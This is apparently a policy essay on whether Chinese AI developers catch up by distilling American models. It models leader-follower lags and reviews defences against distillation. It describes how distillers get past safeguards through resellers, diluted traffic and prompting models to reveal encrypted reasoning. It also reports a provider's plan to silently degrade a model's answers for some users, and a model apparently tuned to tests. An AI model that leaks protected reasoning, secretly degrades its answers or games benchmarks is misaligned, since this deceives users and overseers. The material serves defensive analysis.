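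K3 is similarly uneven. Moonshot reported its results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on the benchmark. K3 was far behind the leading American models at writing working attacks on known software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, finds K3 brittle in a way that suggests it was tuned to the tests, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic and not a neutral judge. K3's success with Arena's voters doesn't settle how capable it is, because the Berkeley experiments of 2023 showed that people can mistake a good imitation of style for quality.

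But a model can be better at tests than at work for reasons unrelated to distillation. A developer may train on problems that resemble the tests, or allow the test questions into its training data. CNAS points out that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skills are easier to extract through distillation, or because companies with few chips concentrate on what customers pay for.

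The weakness may also be temporary. Lebovic says the White House's claim was true until a few months before the memorandum but is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

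## Does easy imitation make racing ahead pointless?

If answers from American models save Chinese developers even a few months of work, every new American model also helps the competition. Some critics of the AI race conclude that the United States gains little by going faster. They argue that followers learn from whatever the leader releases, so a faster leader gives them more to learn from and they speed up too. On this view, racing makes everyone's AI more capable but adds little to the lead, so it isn't worth any caution the leader gave up.

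In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson write that AI knowledge leaks so easily that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind". Their main example is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that a model gets much better if it reasons at length before answering. Until then, a developer who bet on this idea risked wasting time on its chips. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had published R1's training method before o1 appeared. DeepSeek had already started working on reasoning, though OpenAI's success may have persuaded it to put in more effort.

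Arbel and Tokson also object that a race needs a finish line, which AI lacks. A country that gets ahead stays ahead only until its rival catches up, unless it uses the advantage to disable the rival for good, an act they call a geopolitical catastrophe and a moral abomination.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. mtslive's *America First* likewise doubts that China would take over if progress in public American models slowed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is instead sceptical because the top places on benchmarks change hands every month and "confer no durable advantage".

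American companies and officials mostly took R1 as a reason to move faster. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote in *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*, an opinion piece for Fox Business, that it was no huge surprise that someone had replicated parts of o1 after several months. He wanted the United States to build data centres and power stations faster, because otherwise it would be "effectively handing the future to the CCP". David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. An early response to R1 in Lawfare disagreed, arguing that even if Chinese developers had caught up, that would be no reason for "racing harder".

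Lehane and Sacks assume that moving faster produces a lead, and Arbel and Tokson deny it. Who is right depends on how the follower makes progress.

### A model of leader and follower

The model below is an illustration, not a published estimate, and its numbers are round ones that make the arithmetic easy. The leader gains g points a year on some common scale of capability. The follower gains r points a year through its own research. It also copies, and the further behind it is, the more it has to learn, so copying adds k points a year for every point of the gap. If the gap is D points, it changes each year by:

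g − r − kD

The gap stops changing when this expression is zero. Dividing the gap by the leader's speed then gives the lag in time:

D = (g − r) / k

lag = D / g = (1 − r/g) / k

With k = 3, the follower copies at a pace that would close the current gap in a third of a year. But it never fully closes the gap, because the leader keeps advancing and copying slows as the gap shrinks.

| Follower | g | r | k | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
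|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 15 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Only copies, faster leader | 30 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Copies and does research | 15 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Same, faster leader | 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Same, slower leader | 12 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Same, with half the copying | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 |

A follower that only copies stays four months behind however fast the leader goes, so speeding up widens the gap only in points. If the leader stops, the follower gradually reaches the same level and stops there too.

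The outcome is different if the follower also gains 10 points a year from its own research. When the leader speeds up from 15 to 20 points a year, the lag grows from four months to six, and when the leader slows from 15 to 12, the lag shrinks to two. If the leader's pace falls below 10, the follower eventually passes it. This takes about fifteen months if the leader slows to 8 points a year, and about five if it stops completely. After that, the follower has nothing to copy, but it keeps gaining 10 points a year.

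In both cases, Arbel and Tokson are right that once the gap has settled, the follower improves exactly as fast as the leader, even if it does no more research than before. A leader that goes from 15 to 20 points a year therefore speeds up its rival by the same 5 points. Its lead grows by two months, but only for as long as it keeps up the pace. With k = 1, one year at 20 points would widen the gap from 5 points to about 8, and a year after the leader slowed back to 15, the gap would be about 6.

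So racing ahead is futile, in the strict sense, only against a follower that advances only by copying. China also does its own research: DeepSeek designed much of V3 itself, and R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's examples. But a lag of four months fits both kinds of follower in the table, so measuring the lag more precisely won't show how much the United States would lose by slowing down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* and propose asking what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training material and espionage. The two parts correspond roughly to r and k, although smuggled chips would also help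 a follower's own research.

Published estimates resemble the last row of the table. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the Chinese lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. In the model, the lag doubles when k halves, so his estimate would mean distillation accounts for about half of all copying. The rest would come from research papers, staff who change jobs, and ideas that others have already shown to work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimated lag of up to nine months, now that American companies have made distillation harder and Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. This estimate doesn't isolate the effect of k, because losing chips also reduces r.

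### What the model leaves out

The biggest simplification is the assumption that everything the follower discovers adds to what it copies. Some of its research may only duplicate what it would have copied anyway. This affects how long the leader could safely slow down.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, that alone should put China 13 months behind, and the institute calculates that distillation recovers about half of this. On these figures, Chinese developers would make the same progress without copying, but 13 months after the Americans. If the Americans stopped, copying would help the Chinese catch up much sooner, but they would then have nothing left to copy, and their own work might not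 take them past the American level until about 13 months after the stop. In the model above, passing that level takes only five months because the follower builds on what it copied.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a good copied model helps with research on the next one. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could more easily slow down without losing its lead than many people think, and could therefore regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China. That seems right for modest slowdowns, but the conclusion depends on how much Chinese developers can build on copied work, which nobody has measured.

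The model also keeps r fixed whatever the leader does, but a follower's own research depends partly on the leader's example. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source familiar with DeepSeek who says the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were promising. Without ChatGPT, DeepSeek might not be working on language models.

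Knowledge flows the other way too, as when Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1. This raises g, so the leader's speed depends partly on the follower. Capability also isn't really a single number. Graham Webster points out in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that people who need a strong model on their own machines, without asking a developer's permission, can do things with Chinese models that they can't do with American ones, so China is ahead for those users.

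### Imitation in older industries

Other industries have long faced cheap imitation. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) measured how much imitators save, using figures from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these, and the innovating firms estimated the figures for the other 14. The study covered only legal imitation and counted every cost of bringing the copy to market, including factories and marketing.

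Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators spent on average 65% of what the innovator had spent and took 70% of the time. But costs varied widely, and for half of the products they were either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, often because long experience with similar products had given the innovator know-how that no patent revealed. Patents did little to stop imitation. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and for the typical patented product, the patent raised the cost of copying by 11%. The increase was much larger only in drugs, at about 30%.

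AI models look cheaper to copy than the average product in that sample, but still within its range. According to 80,000 Hours, the benefit that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation is like having four times as many chips. A distiller would then need about a quarter of the computing power for the same result. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving customers, so the ratio of the distiller's total costs to the original developer's is probably higher. The time saved is harder to compare because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it took to develop o1.

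Mansfield found that firms introduced new products even though others could copy them for two-thirds of the cost or less. Some relied on a well-known brand or another barrier to keep imitators away. More often, they expected the product to pay for itself even if imitators arrived within a few years. The sample contains only products that were launched, so it can't show how many products firms never developed because they feared imitation. Still, the results count against the idea that a lead is worthless because it is temporary. The value of a temporary lead depends on what its owner can do before others catch up. A company can use that time to sell its product without competition, but it is less obvious what a government gains from having the best AI model for four months.

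### If AI speeds up AI research

The most ambitious answer is that the government, or the companies it protects, could use those months to get further ahead. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, the side with the better models improves faster, and a small lead may grow. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that it will then matter which country is ahead "and by how much". They also see this as a reason to stop distillation, since a country that has used it to get close to the frontier would start the same cycle from a better position.

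The model can accommodate this with a small change. Suppose capability means the amount of research a side's AI can do, and each side's own research raises its capability at a rate s, in proportion to what it already has. Copying works as before, so the gap changes each year by:

(s − k) × D

The gap now grows without limit if self-improvement outpaces copying (s is larger than k), and shrinks towards zero if it is slower. For the gap to grow, the leader's capability would have to increase more than 2.7-fold a year with k = 1, and more than twentyfold with k = 3. Even then, the lag in months would keep shrinking, because the leader would improve so fast that even a huge difference in capability would amount to very little time. Months would therefore be a poor measure of the lead in such a period.

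Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement will be so explosive. They point out that technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that each further gain from scaling up AI models has required multiplying the computing power. They expect chips, factories and electricity to eventually limit how fast AI improves, and China may have the advantage in some of these. If they are right, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves.

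Opinions also differ on whether a company that relies on distillation could develop self-improving AI. According to AI Under Heaven, Beijing would never need to copy America again if a Chinese company managed to distil a system capable of improving itself. But Chinese researchers suggested to Hindustan Times that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have built. The researchers' view seems more plausible for the near future, because a self-improving system needs chips to run its experiments, and distillation doesn't provide them.

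This is probably the best reason to care about a lead of a few months, though it depends on a forecast. It isn't a clear reason to go faster, because in the formula a leader gains as much from lowering k as from raising s by the same amount, and a race to build self-improving systems would leave the least time to make them safe.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model that a company keeps to itself has no customers, so nobody can distil it. American developers already hold back some of their best models for months. ChinaTalk estimates that comparisons of released models therefore understate the American lead by about two months.

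In the model, suppose the leader releases everything with a delay of h years and the follower can copy only what is public. The lag then becomes:

(1 − r/g) / k + h

If the leader delays releasing its models, its lead grows by the full length of the delay. For a leader improving by 15 points a year and a follower with r = 10 and k = 1, a six-month delay increases the lead from four months to ten. Customers would notice no change in the competition, because the follower's models would still be four months behind the ones on sale. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

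This assumes that the leader keeps improving at the same speed without the income from its newest models, and that the follower learns nothing until the leader releases them. The second assumption is doubtful. By Anthropic's own account, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview within five months, although Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. Z.ai may have learned from weaker models that were on sale, or worked hard on a skill that Anthropic had shown to be possible. A follower can also steal an unreleased model. Arbel and Tokson note that AI companies' data centres are less well protected than government sites that hold nuclear secrets.

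Still, holding a model back for safety tests doesn't necessarily shrink the country's lead, contrary to the usual argument for speed over caution. The delay costs the company money, but rivals who want to copy the model also have to wait for its release.

### Chips that nobody can copy

A developer needs computing power to run a model as well as to train it. If both countries had equally good models, the side with 16 times the chips could run about 16 times as many copies at once, serve more customers and set more AI agents to work on research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* distinguishes competition in computing power, models and applications, and finds America far ahead in computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon,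 Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

This lead rests on things that are much harder to copy than a model's answers. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such leads depend on industrial capacity, enormous investment and practical know-how, much as with Mansfield's hard-to-copy products. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes those chip-printing machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

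However, China gets a lot of its computing power from abroad. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent most of them in foreign data centres. Some smugglers have replaced Nvidia's labels with ones from an invented brand. So the American advantage in computing power will last only as long as the United States protects it.

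The advantage also lets American developers slow down while losing less of their lead. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, and American developers could halve the computing power they use for development and lose about three months of lead.

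Lehane's call for more data centres is therefore easier to defend than his talk of a race, because data centres give the United States an advantage that Chinese developers can't extract through an API. But someone can support building more data centres and still want developers to take longer over each model.

### Can a copier overtake?

Arbel and Tokson mention another case of copying that doesn't support their argument. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small company, built on it and overtook Google. A country that slowed down because it believed followers never overtake leaders could be overtaken in the same way.

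The danger depends on r, and some Chinese executives worry that copying keeps r low. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil from other developers' models. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would hardly let it pull ahead. Hindustan Times adds that he admitted ByteDance was falling behind because it did not distil, which it can withstand because it earns money elsewhere. Zhang may have had other motives. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023.

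AI Under Heaven compares China's position with that of the Soviet chip industry. A Soviet official once gave engineers a smuggled American microchip and told them to copy it exactly. In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that this strategy condemned the Soviet Union to second place. The comparison makes the American position look somewhat stronger than it is, because Soviet engineers had to copy a physical object and then manufacture it, while Chinese developers use answers from American models as one ingredient in models they designed themselves.

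If dependence on copying does hold China back, cutting off the copying could backfire. In the model, halving k raises the lag from four months to eight as long as r stays at 10. But if the follower responds by putting more money and talent into its own research, and r rises to 12.5, the gap returns to 5 points and the lag to four months, and the follower is much better able to overtake. In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made a similar argument about chips, warning that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

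The size of this effect is unclear. Chinese companies already have strong reasons to do their own research, and a company that loses its cheapest source of training data may just fall behind, as ByteDance has. Wildeford and Bearman also warn against overestimating China. During the Cold War, American policymakers feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was well ahead. Developers who train their models partly on American models' answers can look more independent than they are. In that case r is lower than it seems, and an American slowdown would be less risky.

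### Amodei's case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, is the best-known argument that an American lead was still worth having after R1. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models and accepted the company's account of its training for the sake of argument, so his reasoning doesn't depend on the accusation. As the head of Anthropic, he had a commercial interest in the lead.

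He guessed that a given level of AI capability becomes about four times cheaper each year, because developers constantly find ways to get the same result with less computing power. DeepSeek's V3 came out roughly a year after comparable American models were trained and was, by his estimate, about a factor of two worse. Given both the trend and this gap in quality, it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much. He praised its engineering but considered its cost in line with the trend, though this was the first time a Chinese company had been the one to show the expected savings. He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce spending, because companies use the savings to train better models.

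Amodei explained R1 differently. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies with a good base model could build a reasoning model at about the same time. He called this a "crossover point" that would soon pass, since everyone would spend hundreds of millions and then billions on such training. If he is right, R1's quick arrival after o1 is weak evidence of how soon China will match more expensive models.

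In the essay, Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, there would be two AI powers, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead in everything. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, those countries might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. DeepSeek was reported to have 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide purchases of that size, but not of $100 billion.

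Amodei's prediction about the crossover point has held up only in part. On Epoch AI's index, the gap widened during 2025, but Kimi K3 narrowed it again in July 2026. Distillation and rented chips may be two of the reasons. Amodei's argument about millions of chips was mostly about owning them, so it is less reassuring if Chinese companies can rent chips they can't buy. In 2026 Anthropic still treated computing power as democracies' main advantage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company expected a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation.

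The weakest part of Amodei's essay is the step from better models to a lasting advantage. He presents it only as a possibility and doesn't say how large a lead it would take. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's later writing by asking which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. Military power also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they value it like a lead in any other important industry, so they would weigh it against the risks in the usual way. They disagree with Amodei about how much is at stake but are closer to him on how to secure a lasting lead, because they also look to chips, data centres and power stations.

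Amodei's view of speed has changed since then. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he still wanted the lead to be "as large as possible" and called for action against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he thinks the size of the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves.

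These positions are compatible if restrictions can make up for lost speed. In the model, when the leader slows from 15 to 12 points a year, the lag of a follower with r = 10 and k = 1 shrinks from four months to two. If the leader also halves the copying, the lag returns to four months, although the gap is 4 points instead of 5. The leader has then slowed by a fifth and kept the same lead in time, provided that it can halve the copying and that the follower doesn't compensate with more research of its own.

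## How well can developers stop distillation?

Saif Khan's estimate implies that distillation makes up only about half of the copying, so American developers would have to stop nearly all distillation to cut the copying in half. If they stopped only half of the distillation, a follower four months behind would end up a little over five months behind, as long as the leader kept its speed.

Some defences keep copiers away from a model, and others make its answers less useful for training. All of them have some downside for honest customers, and copiers have found ways around most of them.

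### Blocked countries and borrowed accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A provider can enforce this kind of block by checking a new customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, but these checks fail when someone else holds the account. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests from blocked countries. Chinese developers also reach the models through cloud companies, and through resellers whose systems automatically hide the customer's identity. To save money, some buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

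Banning accounts used for distillation works only briefly. When Anthropic closed some, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, and one network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Stricter identity checks, such as asking for a passport, would make each new account more expensive. But they would also put off many honest customers, and a reseller could still pay people to sign up under their own names.

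### Comparing accounts with each other

Spreading requests across a large network of accounts makes each account look harmless. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates in June came from more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of at most 26 per account per day. A programmer using an AI coding tool can send more than that in an afternoon.

Providers therefore look for accounts that behave alike, as Anthropic did when it noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had synchronised traffic. The agencies also advise them to watch for subscribers who use far more than their fee would suggest, and for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage.

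Distillers try to avoid detection by mixing unrelated requests into their traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that two well-known detection methods, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an account is either legitimate or contains a complete extraction campaign. The paper proposes a detector for extraction traffic that is spread over several users and diluted with ordinary requests. Dilution costs a reseller with real customers almost nothing, because those customers' requests hide the extraction.

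Distillers are easier to notice when they concentrate on a few skills. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) says they usually do, because copying everything a model can do takes far more of its answers than copying one valuable capability. But the skill distillers most often want is programming, which many honest customers also want, so the two groups are harder to tell apart.

### Locking up the reasoning

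Claude's API returns each reasoning trace as an encrypted block. The customer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the next message, so that the model can continue from its earlier thinking. OpenAI does something similar, so it doesn't have to store the reasoning itself. But a model that can read the encrypted text may also repeat it. In July 2026 independent researchers gave encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the problem.

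Anthropic has since tightened its rules. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error unless a block comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On several models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or by a linked account, which makes it harder for a distiller to move its collection to a new account after a ban.

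The check also causes trouble for honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through, and the API now rejects such edits. Anthropic offers other ways to do both, but developers have to adapt their software. Until they do, they can let the API drop the affected reasoning, though the model may then use many more tokens.

Anthropic first applied the rule to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule doesn't apply to API accounts created before 31 August 2026, but on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. Old accounts are therefore more useful than new ones for distilling Opus, and established resellers probably have some.

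Even if developers could fully protect a model's reasoning, a distiller would still get its final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. The tool use is valuable in agentic work, because the customer's computer usually has to carry out the model's commands and so can record them all. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses this visible material as the baseline in its experiments on how hacking skills pass from a teacher model to a student. A distiller can also ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude.

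### Filters for suspicious requests

A separate model can often recognise requests for a model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, a system trained to sort requests, to spot direct and indirect attempts to extract this reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that people inside and outside the company tried to get past the classifier and that Anthropic fixed the gaps they found.

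Deciding what to do with a flagged request is harder. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic as saying, when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, that requests flagged as distillation would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and that it would inform the user. Informing users is fair to a customer flagged by mistake, but it also immediately shows a distiller which wording to avoid. To make repeated attempts expensive, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. It also limits how much persistent abusers can use.

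Anthropic says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that is the share of honest requests it blocks, it could still wrongly block up to a million out of every billion, and some of those customers would now be charged for a refusal. The classifier also has little evidence of distillation to detect when a distiller asks for ordinary programming work and keeps the results.

### Answers made worse on purpose

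The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, who would then train on poor material without noticing. An obvious block only sends a distiller elsewhere, since some Chinese developers have software that automatically switches to another route. But the agencies also say these developers test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. For mathematics or code, the tests can be as simple as comparing the result with a known answer or running the program.

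Silent interference puts honest customers at greater risk than a block, because a company suspected by mistake could receive faulty code and use it. Anthropic has already announced silent interference for a related purpose. In June it said it would make Fable 5 less effective for work on developing frontier language models without telling users, and it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), quoting the announcement, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. The measure was separate from Anthropic's visible measure against distillation.

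Researchers have tried to make answers harmful to a student while keeping them useful to a reader. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It changes how the teacher picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the teacher picks token x with a probability proportional to exp(score), where:

score(x) = log p(x) + λ · Δ(x)

Δ(x) ≈ [ log s(x; θ + εg) − log s(x; θ) ] / ε

Here p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token. The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. This model has parameters θ, and s is the probability it gives to the token. g is the direction of change in θ that makes the stand-in worse at a chosen task fastest, and ε is a small step in that direction. Δ is positive if the slightly damaged stand-in gives the token a higher probability than the undamaged one does. Training on that token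 then pushes a similar student towards the same damage. λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the teacher answers normally.

Suppose the next word of a solution has a 60% chance of being "multiply" and a 40% chance of being "add". If "add" gets a bonus λΔ of 0.4 and "multiply" gets none, the two become about equally likely. Over a long solution, the teacher picks many words that it would otherwise have picked less often, and some of them lead it to a wrong answer.

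On a set of school mathematics problems, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40% but also cut the teacher's by 20%, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). No provider could sell a model with that handicap to everyone, so it could use the method only on suspected distillers, which would again depend on detecting them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such defences fail once the distiller trains the student further with reinforcement learning, which every leading developer does anyway.

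### Watermarks

A watermark makes a model's answer recognisable without spoiling it. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the preference in a long enough text. A student model trained on many such texts may learn the preference too.

Watermarks are meant "to *detect* rather than *prevent* distillation", as *DistillGuard* (2026) puts it. They could supply the evidence that was missing in 2025. But if OpenAI had marked all of GPT-4o's answers in the same way, V3 could have picked up the mark from web pages, as DeepSeek says it picked up other traces of OpenAI's models. To rule that out, OpenAI would have needed a separate key for the suspicious accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* adds that most schemes alter the model's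 choice of words, so customers may notice some loss of quality. A distiller can also weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the answers, or avoid it by asking only for grades, which are too short to carry a watermark.

### Shared warnings

Distillers spread their work over several companies, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Providers exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. After July 2026, OpenAI used the forum to share what it had learned about the extraction of hidden reasoning. It said other companies' models had the same weakness, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

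A warning about a technique stays useful until every provider has fixed the weakness it exploits. Lists of accounts and payment cards go out of date much faster if distillers replace them within hours. Honest customers could also lose access to several models if one provider lists them by mistake.

### Anthropic's measurements of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

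Anthropic made these measurements itself, no outsider has checked them, and they exclude any extraction it failed to detect. Suppose Anthropic used to detect 80 of every 100 reasoning tokens that distillers took. If it cut those 80 by 90% and the other 20 were unaffected, distillers would still get 28, a total reduction of 72%. With a 99% cut, they would still get about 21. The undetected share may also have grown, because a distiller that learns to avoid the classifier disappears from the count just like one that gives up.

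A 99 per cent cut would still leave Alibaba with about 7.5 billion of its estimated 755 billion tokens, nearly twice what DeepSeek used to train the six models it distilled from R1. Smaller operations would suffer more. A cut of 90 to 99 per cent would leave Z.ai with between 0.17 and 1.7 billion of its estimated 17 billion tokens.

Despite these reservations, the results are probably the best evidence so far that a provider can make distillation much harder. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic to achieve them. It probably would not have done so if it thought the effect was small, although it also has an interest in showing Washington that it takes the problem seriously.

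### What OpenAI changed after July

In the July 2026 campaign, 4,000 users sent the most conspicuous requests, but OpenAI connected similar prompts to more than 15,000 users. It says it had stopped the whole cluster by 28 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators got the models themselves to reveal the reasoning rather than breaking the company's encryption.

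The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI responded by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening its sign-up controls and monitoring more closely for connected networks. OpenAI also blocked a way for someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning to recover the text. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI now checks answers as the model writes them and holds back any that might expose hidden reasoning. OpenAI had yet to bring versions of its models that run on partners' systems up to the same standard.

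These repairs left a large gap. In a later internal test, OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September, with its original safeguards. They succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. OpenAI designed and ran the test, so the 0.2% figure needs the same caution as Anthropic's results. The 54.0% figure is more credible because it is embarrassing for OpenAI, which began releasing Astra weeks after the July campaign.

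### Did the copiers move to Astra?

In October The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identifies the models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

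Anonymous sources also said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences seemed looser, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The allegations remain unverified, and the article notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support them.

DeepSeek could have had time for distillation. Anthropic's stricter rules covered accounts created from 31 August, Astra came out a few days later, and DeepSeek then had about six weeks to collect answers and train on them. OpenAI's own test shows that Astra's hidden reasoning was poorly protected at first.

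But if the two companies did use Astra, Anthropic's restrictions weren't necessarily the reason. Distillers go after strong new models anyway, as MiniMax did when it moved half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. The security agencies also say Chinese developers were drawing on several American companies at once long before Anthropic tightened its controls. To show that the restrictions pushed distillers from Claude to Astra, someone would have to compare the traffic to both before and after the change.

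### Why the weakest provider matters most

Even if this report turns out to be wrong, one provider's defences can push distillers to another provider. Suppose a usable answer costs a distiller 10 cents from one provider and 12 cents from another whose model is equally good. If the first provider improves its defences until an answer costs $10, its model becomes a hundred times more expensive to copy, but the distiller can switch to the other provider and pay only a fifth more than before.

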